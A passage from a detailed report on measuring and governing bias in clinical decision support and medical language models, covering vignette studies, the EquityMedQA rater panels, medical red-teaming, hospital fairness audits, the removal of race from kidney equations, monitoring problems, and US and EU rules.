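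By contrast, *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports a "90% bias rate" for ChatGPT-4o when researchers changed the demographic labels on real, anonymised case reports. The researchers say their results measure relative decisions in a controlled setting and do not directly predict errors in care. Differences in question format may explain part of the disagreement between studies. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only by name. Switching between rating and ranking had effects as large as those of the names.

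A poorly written vignette can also hide bias. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in each case, and two of the four models repeated it every time. These models gave all patients equal ratings only because they had copied the number, so the researchers removed it from the main test.

### When the answer should change

Different recommendations for different patients can be fair. A pregnant woman and a man with the same abdominal pain need different tests, so *EQUITRIAGE* excluded pregnancy and conditions such as testicular and ovarian complaints from its swaps. Where a patient lives can change the most likely diagnosis, and a patient who cannot afford a drug may need a cheaper one.

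Giving everyone the same answer can also be wrong. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about a Black patient in intensive care who is increasingly short of breath although the oxygen monitor shows 98%. Pulse oximeters miss low oxygen more often in Black patients, so a good answer would include a warning that the reading may be too high.

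They therefore asked raters whether the ideal answers to two versions of a question should differ, how the model's answers did differ, and whether the pair showed bias. The combinations have different implications:

| | The model gives the same answer | The model gives different answers |
|---|---|---|
| The ideal answers are the same | No sign of bias | Possible bias, such as a weaker painkiller for a Black patient with the same kidney stone |
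| The ideal answers differ | Possible bias, such as trusting the oximeter equally for everyone | Fair if each answer suits its patient |

Even experts find it hard to decide which row a case belongs in. The health-equity experts in the study agreed no more often than expected by chance on whether the ideal answers should differ, and the physicians agreed only slightly more often.

### What a vignette leaves out

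Altered vignettes differ only in the patient's group label, but real patients' records also differ in the clinical facts they include. Suppose two groups each contain 100 people having a heart attack. The doctors' notes mention chest pain for 90 in Group A but only 60 in Group B, perhaps because Group B patients often lacked an interpreter. A model that recommends urgent tests only when the notes mention chest pain will catch 90% of the heart attacks in Group A and 60% in Group B. It would still pass an altered-vignette test, because changing the label alone would not change its recommendation.

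Stating a patient's race may also make a model unusually careful, since developers train models to handle such labels cautiously. Real notes often suggest identity through a name instead. Young and Matthews repeated their test with names alone, using two for each group, and again found no difference that remained significant after correction. One model seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than the White man's, by an average of 0.13 points when he was called Greg Baker but only 0.01 when he was called Todd Walsh. If they had used only Greg Baker, they might have mistaken an effect of that particular name for an effect of race or sex.

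The way patients write can also affect the models' advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, researchers changed non-clinical features of patients' messages, and the advice became less accurate in ways that would reduce patients' care.

epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool for the public. It reports no significant effect of race, gender or access to care in 960 answers, although TechBriefly (2026) notes that the confidence intervals did not rule out clinically meaningful differences. However, the odds of less urgent advice were nearly 12 times higher in cases where the symptoms were played down. If people in one ethnic group tend to understate their pain, they could get worse advice even from a model that ignores ethnicity.

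### How researchers built EquityMedQA

Another approach is to have people judge a model's answers for bias. In 2024, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Google, published EquityMedQA, a collection of questions designed to provoke biased answers. They used it to test Med-PaLM 2, a Google medical model that newer systems have outperformed. Most of the questions resemble what patients would ask rather than clinicians, so the results apply only indirectly to clinical decision support.

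The collection has 4,619 items in seven sets, counting each pair of questions as one item.

| Set | Items | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended adversarial queries | 182 | People wrote questions on six health topics, often with a false or offensive premise, typing errors or unclear intent |
| Equity in health AI | 300 | People wrote well-meant questions that could still draw a biased answer, such as how to get lung cancer screening without insurance |
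| Failure-based, manual | 150 | People studied biased answers from Med-PaLM 2 and wrote new questions to provoke similar failures |
| Failure-based, automated | 3,558 | Med-PaLM 2 rewrote earlier questions, and automatic filters removed poor versions |
| Tropical and infectious diseases | 106 | The researchers invented patients with 52 diseases in places where those diseases are common |
| Altered context, manual | 123 pairs | People changed details such as race, sex or location in eight basic questions |
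| Altered context, automated | 200 pairs | Med-PaLM 2 made similar changes to 20 basic questions, covering more identities |

Both failure-based sets started from 121 answers that at least one of three physicians had judged biased. For the manual set, the researchers wrote questions in three rounds and studied the model's new answers after each round. For the automated set, Med-PaLM 2 generated 120 candidate questions from each original question. Raters generally found less bias in answers to the automated questions than in answers to human-written ones.

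A panel of nine outside experts, from fields including law, housing, education and medicine, helped define bias for the raters. After discussions with the panel, the researchers added questions about specific kinds of bias, such as stereotyping. After studying the model's mistakes, they also added failure to challenge a biased premise as a kind of bias. The paper includes an earlier version of the rating form, which shows that the test changed.

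### How physicians, equity experts and lay people differed

Three groups (11 physicians, nine health-equity experts and 262 members of the US public) rated Med-PaLM 2's answers to the same 238 questions, some ordinary and some adversarial.

| Share of answers with minor or significant bias | Physicians | Equity experts | Lay raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all individual ratings | 8% | 22% | 43% |
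| Majority vote on each answer | 2% | 8% | 21% |

Equity experts did not always report more bias than physicians. Across the EquityMedQA sets as a whole, equity experts reported bias at a rate of 13% and physicians at 14%.

Lay raters also differed by age and race. Those aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, compared with 22% for those aged 65 or over. Black raters reported it in 59% and White raters in 37%, a difference that remained significant after adjustment for age and gender. Men and women did not differ significantly.

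Within each group, raters often disagreed about which answers were biased. The published statistics imply that two physicians agreed about 87% of the time. But each physician rated only 8% of answers as biased, so two physicians labelling answers at random at that rate would agree about 85% of the time (0.92² + 0.08²). Chance-adjusted agreement was 0.09 for physicians, 0.12 for equity experts and 0.02 for lay raters, where 1 is perfect.

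Nobody had an independent list of the biased answers, so a group that reports more bias is not necessarily more accurate. Lay raters may notice harms that physicians miss, or they may report bias when they lack the knowledge to judge. Experts can also miss bias. When Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and White people, only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts reported it, so a majority vote would have counted the answer as unbiased.

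A typical lay rater judged three answers in 13 minutes, while a typical physician judged 344 items at about one minute each, so tiredness or haste could explain some of the difference between the groups. Profession and personal background are also hard to separate, because the researchers could not report the experts' demographics and five of the nine equity experts had medical training.

### Diverse raters and diverse design teams

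These results are a good reason to include different kinds of people in a test panel. A developer who took a majority vote of physicians alone would have reported bias in 2% of answers, but could have reported 21% by asking the public.

All the raters in these tests judged the same model, so their backgrounds affected the measured bias but not what a patient would read. The tests therefore do not show that a diverse design team builds a fairer product, and the experiments on development teams gave that claim little support.

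### Medical red-teaming since EquityMedQA

Red-teaming means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025), 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals wrote 376 different prompts and looked for problems with safety, privacy, accuracy and bias. Each team had at least one physician and one computer scientist or engineer, and the organisers asked for realistic requests rather than tricks. Six medically trained reviewers then checked the answers. The mix of professions is useful for finding clinical errors, but it does not show that patients or people from badly served groups took part.

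*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes an automated red-teaming system with 415 items that test for bias. Physicians selected 304 from a public dataset, and three clinicians wrote the other 111. They chose items likely to provoke bias, so a high failure rate shows that a model has weaknesses but does not measure how often real patients would encounter them.

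People who have experienced a stereotype may recognise subtle forms of it that others miss. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), a study from outside medicine, reviews evidence for this and warns of possible psychological harm, because participants have to provoke harmful statements about their own group from the model and then evaluate them. A developer who asks patients to do this should pay them, offer support and let them stop at any time.

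### What a panel's record must contain

A bias score means little without details of the people who produced it. Suppose a panel were 80% people aged 65 or over and 20% people aged 18 to 24, and each age group reported bias as often as it did for Med-PaLM 2. The panel would report bias in about 31% of ratings. If the proportions were reversed, the figure would be 59% for the same answers. The record should therefore contain at least the following:

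| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Each rater's profession, training and relevant experience of illness or care | Physicians and lay raters gave very different scores |
| Self-reported age, ethnicity and other relevant characteristics | Younger and Black lay raters reported more bias |
| Recruitment, payment, ties to the developer and dropouts | In the lay panel, 50 of 312 recruits dropped out partway |
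| The exact instructions and definition of bias | Raters can report only what they understand the question to cover |
| The number of ratings per person and per answer, and the time taken | One physician rated 3,006 items and another only 96, so one person's habits could dominate |
| Results for each group of raters, their agreement and the rule for combining ratings | Majority voting halved the lay raters' figure, from 43% to 21% |
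| The model version, its settings and the full answers | Another panel can then rate the same material |

A red team's record should also include the number of attempts, because ten failures in 20 prompts is a much higher failure rate than ten in 2,000. If the panel is small, an independent reviewer can check the individual records in confidence, as with a small design team.

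## Evidence from systems in clinical use

A panel's ratings and a table of sensitivities describe a system before clinicians rely on it. Evidence from hospitals that already use a CDSS can show whether equal error rates lead to equal care.

### How equal predictions lead to unequal care

Clinicians follow advice selectively, and an experiment can measure whether they follow it more often for some patients than for others. In a hypothetical experiment, doctors read a case of chest pain, decide whether to order a heart scan, see a system's advice to order one and then decide again. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, read about a White man, and the other half read about a Black woman with the same symptoms. Before the advice, 60% order the scan for the man and 50% for the woman. Afterwards, 80% order it for the man and 60% for the woman. The advice is the same in both versions and makes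 a scan more likely for both patients, but it doubles the gap between them from 10 percentage points to 20. Without the first decision, the researchers could not tell how much of the final gap came from the way doctors used the advice.

Hospitals also differ in how often staff act on alerts. In the invented figures below, the system flags 100 patients in each group. Staff act on 80% of alerts at Hospital X and 40% at Hospital Y, which has fewer nurses. Each hospital treats the two groups the same.

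| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged at Hospital X | 80 | 20 |
| Patients flagged at Hospital Y | 20 | 80 |
| Flagged patients at X whom staff act on | 64 | 16 |
| Flagged patients at Y whom staff act on | 8 | 32 |
| All flagged patients whom staff act on | 72 (72%) | 48 (48%) |

If each hospital checked only its own alerts, both would report equal treatment. The gap appears only when someone combines their records.

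A model's accuracy can vary between sites too. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites an outside test in which Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, far below the advertised figure.

Shortages after the alert can have a similar effect. Suppose a clinic flags 100 patients in each group for a diabetes programme with 100 places, and fills the places in the order patients phone back. If many Group B patients work shifts and phone late, Group A might get 70 of the places, even though the model flagged both groups equally.

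Patients and treatments also change after the evaluation. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 model whose AUC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period. Some of this variation may be due to chance, but an average for all patients could also hide a lasting decline in one group.

### How many hospitals check for bias

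The best figures on local checks come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2023 answers from 2,425 hospitals. According to a University of Minnesota summary, about 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and of those, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy and 44% for bias. These figures imply that fewer than three in ten hospitals both used predictive models and checked them for bias.

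The shares rose the following year. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* counts hospitals that had checked all or most of their models, and its 2023 figures differ slightly from Nong's.

| Hospitals using predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked all or most models for accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Checked all or most models for bias | 45% | 56.9% |
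| Monitored models after introducing them | Not asked | 58.1% |

The share of hospitals that checked their models for bias in 2024 rises to 74% if it includes those that checked only a few of them. Another 21% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had checked.

These numbers probably overstate how thoroughly hospitals evaluate predictive AI. One person, usually the head of information technology, answers for each hospital, and about half of hospitals do not reply. The survey asked what proportion of predictive AI the hospital had evaluated on its own or its health system's data (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*). A hospital that once compared accuracy for men and women could give the same answer as one that tests every model each year for a dozen groups.

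The hospitals that check least may also be those whose patients are most at risk. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports significantly lower rates of evaluation at small, remote hospitals and at those serving deprived areas. In the invented example, Hospital Y, where most Group B patients go, would therefore be the less likely of the two hospitals to look for a problem.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that in 2025, 69% of hospitals used predictive AI, 77% used generative AI such as language models, and 54% used AI of either kind for clinical decision support. It does not report how many hospitals checked their AI for bias. The earlier questions about bias covered only predictive AI, so the answers give no information about checks on language models, which are harder to test. All these figures are for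 the United States and may not apply to countries that fund and regulate hospitals differently.

### A fairness audit at Stanford

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) records the work of an audit in more detail than a survey answer does. Jonathan Lu also led the review that found gaps in the documentation of Epic's models. In the 2022 paper, the researchers audited two models that predict death within a year. Stanford wanted to use them to decide which patients to offer a conversation about their wishes for end-of-life care. Epic's model had 46 inputs, and Stanford's own had 13,189.

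The researchers asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within one year, or within two years in primary care. If the answer was no, they counted the patient as high risk. They used this question because waiting to see who died would have delayed the audit by a year or more. The answers were a proxy for death, as cost was a proxy for need in the algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs. In earlier studies, the question's sensitivity for actual deaths ranged from 12% to 93%.

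| | Primary care | Cancer wards | General hospital wards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who answered | 70 | 2 | 18 |
| Usable answers, Epic model | 338 | 150 | 305 |
| Usable answers, Stanford model | Not tested | 114 | 225 |
| Sensitivity, Epic model | 37% | 27% | 20% |
| Sensitivity, Stanford model | Not tested | 89% | 69% |
| Hours of staff time | 145 | 88 | 111 |

The comparison between the two models slightly favours Stanford's, because clinicians could see its flag while they answered. One of the two cancer doctors sometimes consulted the flag for patients with rare cancers.

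Neither model performed differently for men and women. But on the cancer wards, the Epic model flagged 28 of the 105 high-risk patients and none of the 13 who were Hispanic men with their race recorded as "Other". The published confidence interval for these men runs from 0% to 0% because the researchers estimated it by resampling the 13 results, which were all zero. An exact method gives an interval of 0% to about 25%.

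If the model were equally sensitive for everyone, chance would produce a result this poor in a particular group of 13 about once in 75 audits. But Lu and colleagues examined dozens of groups, so one such result is not very surprising. Some patients also appear more than once because they returned to hospital, and the same two doctors supplied every answer.

The predicted risks make chance a less likely explanation. Among all 17 Hispanic men in this group, the model's predictions added up to 1.4 deaths, while doctors would not have been surprised if 13 of the men had died. That is a ninefold difference, compared with threefold for all patients on the cancer wards. Either the model underestimated these men's risk or the doctors overestimated it. Lu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation but say they cannot be certain without a record of who died. The result is a good reason to investigate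 before using the model on those wards.

The audit took an average of 115 hours per setting over eight to ten months, including 48 hours of data analysis. Where the researchers had to recruit clinicians, organising a gift of chocolates took about 24 hours, more than three times as long as the clinicians spent answering. The researchers estimate that a repeat would take about 75 hours. At that rate, a hospital with 20 models would need 1,500 hours, or most of a year's work for one person.

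Poor data caused many of the difficulties. When the researchers linked clinicians' answers to predictions and demographic records, they lost about a quarter of the answers for the Epic model and over 40% for Stanford's. Earlier work at a Stanford clinic had found that recorded race and ethnicity often differed from patients' own descriptions. Someone with special access also had to extract Epic's predictions from the records system.

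In a survey after the results, eight of ten respondents named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits, and five named lack of access to data. All ten said results for separate patient groups would affect the decision to use a model. But the respondents were the paper's co-authors, who are probably more interested in fairness audits than most hospital managers.

Both models may have changed since the audit, which examined only their predictions. Finding out whether Hispanic men were less likely to have the conversation would require counting the conversations that took place.

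### Removing race from the kidney equation

Some of the clearest evidence of how a calculation affects patients comes from equations that are mostly not machine learning. Doctors use a short formula to estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood, based on a blood test, age and sex. Until recently, the formula also included whether the patient was Black. When US institutions removed race, they created a natural experiment. Researchers can compare patients' care before and after the change, which they did not control.

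Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, trace the history of race adjustment in equations that estimate kidney function. The first widely used equation, from 1999, raised the estimate for every Black patient by 21%, on the grounds that Black people had more muscle on average. A later one raised it by 16%. In the United States, a patient can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when the estimate falls to 20. A 16% increase raised a Black patient's estimate from 18 to 20.9, so that patient could not yet start building up waiting time, although a patient of any other race with the same blood test could.

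In 2021, a task force of 97 experts and patients recommended removing race from the equation. Some kidney specialists saw this as an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought using a crude racial category was itself unscientific. Besides changing the equation, the national transplant network required every transplant centre, from January 2023, to look for Black patients whom the old equation had delayed and restore their lost waiting time.

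HealthDay (2026) reports on a national study of 181,314 transplant candidates by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. By June 2025, 21,119 people had regained a median of 1.7 years. Using an interrupted time series, the researchers projected the earlier trend forward and checked for a jump when the policy began. Transplants jumped by 5.3 per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, while the change of 0.6 per 1,000 among all other candidates was not statistically significant. Rates then declined slowly at the same pace in both groups.

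The comparison with other candidates makes the finding more convincing, since a general rise in transplants should have helped everyone. It does not prove that the policy left nobody worse off. Black candidates made up 31% of the total, so if the number of kidneys had been fixed, their gain would have meant about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for the others. Oza (2026), in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, quotes an editorial that described the study as "debunking faulty zero-sum concerns". Khazanchi was more cautious and told Oza that more kidneys may have become available in those years. In that case, other candidates might have received more transplants without the policy, though they did no worse than before.

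Accounts differ on what share of Black candidates benefited. Oza gives 27%, while CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings gained time in the first year. Dividing the 21,119 by the roughly 56,000 Black candidates in the national study gives about 37%, so the counts probably cover different sets of people. By any of these figures, most Black candidates regained no time, many of them because the old equation had never delayed them.

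Others had lost time but could not prove it. Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black patients at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago who appeared on the national list as possible candidates for a correction.

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Regained waiting time | 109 |
| Had no qualifying blood test in the centre's records | 104 |
| Had already received a transplant | 26 |
| Had left the waiting list | 26 |
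| Had died | 9 |

To qualify, a patient needed an old result above 20 with the racial adjustment and 20 or below without it. Someone whose earlier tests were at another clinic, or who saw no doctor until their kidneys failed, might have no such result. At two other centres, the shares who regained time were 26% and 54%. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, an announcement from Khazanchi's institution, also mentions variation between centres.

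Khazanchi worries that the policy favours people who had regular care. The Northwestern data support this only in part, because patients who regained waiting time and those who did not were similar in insurance, education and neighbourhood deprivation. But the study included only patients who had already reached a waiting list, and those with the least care may never reach one.

The Northwestern paper also mixes up a mean and a median, which affects one of its conclusions. The 109 patients regained 298 years in total, a mean of 2.7 years each, and the abstract correctly gives the median as 1.7. The results section swaps the two figures, and the discussion then compares a "median" of 2.74 years with an earlier prediction of 1.9 and concludes that the old equation did more harm than expected. With the correct median, the delay was slightly shorter than predicted.

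### Lung, heart and other equations

A lower estimate of kidney function brings a patient closer to a transplant, but can also lead a doctor to reduce a drug's dose or withhold the drug. The National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several US pharmacy organisations called for a nationwide move to race-free estimates in decisions about medicines. McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, reports that health systems have adopted the race-free 2021 equation unevenly, so the same blood test may still lead to different decisions in different places.

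Removing race from lung tests brings a similar mixture of gains and losses. A doctor compares the volume of air a patient can blow out with the volume expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and older equations set a lower expected volume for Black people. Suppose a Black patient blows out 3.0 litres, and the expected volume is 4.0 litres without race and 3.4 litres with it. The patient's result is 75% of the expected volume without race and 88% with it. If a result below 80% counts as impaired, only the race-free equation classifies the patient as impaired. The patient may then get treatment, or compensation for lung damage at work, which can depend on these tests, Oza reports. But the same result could cost someone a job that requires healthy lungs, or lead a surgeon to decide that an operation is too risky.

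With heart disease, the race adjustment worked in the other direction. *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, by the US health policy organisation KFF, describes a calculator that estimated a higher ten-year risk for Black patients than for other patients with equivalent risk factors. Doctors may therefore have prescribed them cholesterol-lowering statins disproportionately often. Removing race would lower their estimated risk, so fewer would qualify for statins. Whether this would benefit those patients depends on whether the higher estimates were accurate.

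A hospital therefore cannot assume that dropping race from a tool will help the group the tool once singled out. In the UK diabetes model tested with subgroup net benefit, including ethnicity helped Asian patients get referrals. Each change needs its own follow-up, and there are many to make. The trade magazine For The Record describes a study that found 48 clinical calculators using race, of which seven had since dropped it. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from such tools. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, notes that research on racial bias in healthcare AI is deepest for bias against Black patients; the evidence for other groups is much thinner.

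### What monitoring adds

Someone had to follow the patients to find that 104 people at one hospital would regain nothing because their old blood tests were missing. A roster of the kidney task force could prove only that patients took part in the decision, and laboratory comparisons could show only how accurate the new equation was.

Monitoring a CDSS means recording, for each patient group, whether staff responded to each alert, how soon, what they did and how the patient fared. A busy hospital could detect differences in response times within weeks. If nurses reach Group A patients a median of 12 minutes after an alert and Group B patients after 40, the hospital could check whether Group B's alerts come mostly at night or from understaffed wards. A faster response does not prove that patients benefit, but the hospital can start to fix a long delay without waiting for deaths or complications.

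In an assurance case, a developer can use these records to test the claim that staff respond equally to alerts for every group. Before release, the developer could only assume this.

### How an alert can distort the evidence about itself

The most serious weakness of monitoring is that a successful alert changes the outcome it predicted. Suppose that in each of two groups, 100 patients will deteriorate without help, and the system flags 80 of them. Staff respond quickly in Group A and prevent half of the flagged deteriorations, but they prevent only a tenth in Group B.

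| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would deteriorate without help | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, patients whom the system flags | 80 | 80 |
| Flagged patients whom staff save from deteriorating | 40 | 8 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 72 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity calculated from the hospital's records | 67% | 78% |

True sensitivity is 80% in both groups. But the records count only patients who deteriorated, so the system appears to work better for Group B, whose patients got worse care. The alerts for the 40 patients saved in Group A look like false alarms. If the developer retrained the model on these records, it would rate similar patients as low risk and might stop flagging them, even though the alert had helped patients like them.

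Randomisation avoids this problem. A hospital could introduce the alert on its wards in random order and compare wards that have it with those still waiting, separately for each patient group. The system would calculate scores on every ward from the start, but staff on the waiting wards would not see them. Hospitals rarely do this, partly because they tend to switch software on everywhere at once, and partly because withholding an alert can seem unethical. The ethical objection is weaker when nobody yet knows whether the alert helps, and under this plan every ward gets it eventually.

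Without randomisation, researchers depend on comparisons like the one at Stanford, between patients just above and just below the threshold for the deterioration alert. The estimated benefit there was uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction. For a group that made up a tenth of the patients, the uncertainty would be about 30 points, so the hospital could not tell whether the alert had greatly helped that group or harmed it. Before-and-after studies can include far more people, as the kidney study did, but anything else that changed at the same time may explain part of the result.

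Outcomes can also arrive too late to be useful. The policy on waiting time took effect in January 2023, and the national results appeared in March 2026. A hospital that replaces its model every year may never collect enough outcomes from a small patient group to assess any one version. It can pool results with other hospitals that use the same version. It can also record the date, version and threshold with every alert so that nobody mistakes evidence about an old model for evidence about the current one.

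## What laws and standards accept as evidence

Developers and hospitals may have to show evidence of fairness to regulators as well as to patients and staff. Binding rules mostly concern documents, the way a CDSS treats patients and what happens after its release. Voluntary guidelines are more likely to recommend a diverse team. None of the rules or guidelines covered here requires a demographically diverse design team or sets a numerical limit on the gap between patient groups.

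### A US ban on discriminatory decision support

In the United States, the most direct rule is section 92.210 of the federal regulations against discrimination in healthcare. It binds hospitals, insurers and other bodies that receive funding from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Under the text in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the government's online copy of the regulations, these bodies must:

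1. not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of decision support tools
2. make reasonable, continuing efforts to find the tools they use whose inputs measure any of these characteristics
3. make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they find

The second and third duties have applied since 1 May 2025. The definition of a tool includes non-automated methods, so it covers a kidney equation on a printed card as well as a machine-learning model. A company that only sells software is not covered by the rule unless it receives such funding itself, so the hospital has the duty even if it cannot inspect the model.

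A search based on inputs will find many tools, because clinical models commonly use age or sex, but it can miss the source of a problem. The algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs did not use race as an input. If it used age or sex, a hospital would still have to examine it, but the inputs would not direct the hospital's attention to race.

The regulation does not define "reasonable efforts". When HHS issued it in 2024, the department listed some factors it might consider:

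- the hospital's size and resources
- whether staff used the tool as its developer intended
- what the developer had told the hospital about possible discrimination
- whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools

A hospital could therefore offer an inventory of its tools, the developers' documents, results for each patient group and a record of the changes it made. A list of the people on a developer's team would add little, because the rule concerns how the hospital uses the tool.

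If HHS finds discrimination, it can require a remedy, including for former patients. The restoration of lost waiting time for kidney transplants was a similar remedy, although the transplant network ordered it under its own policy.

### Unintended gaps in US civil rights law

US law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact, in which a neutral policy disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. Group-fairness measures are mainly evidence of disparate impact. An alert that catches 80% of sick White patients and 60% of sick Black patients has an unequal effect even if nobody at the hospital wanted or expected it, and the figures don't show whether anyone did.

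Two federal departments no longer treat disparate impact as a violation of Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The Department of Justice (2025) rescinded parts of its Title VI regulations in December 2025 to carry out an executive order, and HHS (2026) announced a similar rule in July 2026. The HHS rule took effect immediately and without public consultation, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

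HHS presents the change as a return to equal protection. *HHS Restores Individual-Based Civil Rights* (Lucas, 2026) quotes the department's civil rights director as saying that it will not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". The opposing argument is that an algorithm can harm a group without anyone intending it, as the cost-predicting algorithm did, so a test of intent can miss serious harm.

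Under Title VI, a gap in sensitivity no longer establishes a violation by itself. It could still be part of the evidence for intentional discrimination, for example if managers knew about the gap and left it uncorrected because of whom it harmed.

The effect of the Title VI change on section 92.210 is less clear. That section belongs to a separate set of regulations, but their enforcement procedures and some of their prohibited grounds come from Title VI. Section 92.210 does not specify whether an unintended gap counts as discrimination. The change does not concern sex, age or disability, and states can give patients more protection than federal law does.

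Closing a gap between racial groups can itself create legal risk. A hospital that lowered the alert threshold only for Black patients would be intentionally treating patients differently by race. The hospital would probably be safer finding a cause other than race, such as missing test results, and correcting it for everyone.

### The end of source attributes

A hospital can check a tool for discrimination more easily if the developer discloses how the tool works. Since January 2025, developers who want federal certification for their electronic health record software have had to disclose 31 "source attributes" of any predictive tool they supply with it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on and how developers will monitor it.

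Several attributes concern fairness directly. The developer has to describe how it tried to make the tool's output fair and report fairness results from test data, but it can mark results from outside data as unavailable. The rule does not specify which fairness measure to use, what result is acceptable or who should be on the design team.

This duty is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, issued its final HTI-5 rule in October 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the main effective date at 60 days after publication, which Nonalgorithmic gives as 28 December. The source attributes are therefore still compulsory in early December. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers will also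 no longer have to manage the risks of predictive tools.

ONC had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to its fact sheet on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule removes only 14, but it still makes the proposed cut to the AI requirements.

Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons for the proposed removal: clinicians rarely opened the information during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the non-discrimination rule. A large majority of commenters opposed the removal. Some replied that the information was mainly for hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams, which answers the first reason well. The third reason is weak for the many tools that FDA does not review, because only the non-discrimination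 rule applies to them.

Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. Runquist offers sample clauses, a checklist to use before buying, and criteria for deciding whether a model should keep race or ancestry as an input. A large hospital group may be able to insist on such terms, but a small hospital has less bargaining power. Small, remote hospitals already evaluate their models less often, so they could lose the most from the change.

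### FDA guidance on devices and decision support

FDA reviews decision support software only if it is legally a medical device. Under a law passed in 2016, software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline
- it supports a health professional's decisions about care
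- it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently

A program that warns of a drug interaction and shows the relevant guideline would probably meet all four conditions, but one that reads heart scans would fail the first. The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026 and widened the range of software it does not intend to regulate. In the guidance, it encourages developers to describe their data so that clinicians can judge whether the data represent their patients.

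FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that developers report performance for relevant patient groups, explain how well their data represent the intended patients, and plan how they will monitor the device. The recommendations are not binding and set no maximum performance gap between groups. In 2021, FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published joint principles that call for multidisciplinary expertise throughout a product's life, which supports professional rather than demographic diversity.

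FDA authorisation is seldom evidence about patient outcomes. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that the agency had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025 and that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of them.

### US policy on diverse teams

The clearest federal support for diverse teams is in the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It recommends that a team diverse in, for example, demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds inform decisions about AI risk throughout a system's life. It also recommends documenting the participation of the people who establish a system's context, so a list of team members would not be enough. The framework does not specify a required mix or number of people.

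In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. A developer who relies on the framework's 2023 recommendation should therefore cite that version in the assurance case.

Other federal policies affect how organisations choose people. A January 2025 executive order directed agencies to make contractors and grant recipients certify that they run no diversity programmes that violate anti-discrimination law. HHS (2026) announced in September that admissions at Duke University's medical school had violated Title VI and section 1557, which section 92.210 implements.

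The Duke finding concerns students, not software teams. The legal risk comes from selecting people by race or sex, and none of these policies makes it unlawful for a team to be demographically diverse. A developer can recruit a nurse from a rural clinic, or someone who has spent years helping a patients' association, for what they know. If members volunteer demographic information after joining, the developer should keep it separate from the reasons for choosing them.

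### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts data and diverse teams in different legal categories. Article 10 sets binding requirements for the data used to develop high-risk systems. The developer must examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, affect their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom clinicians will use the system.

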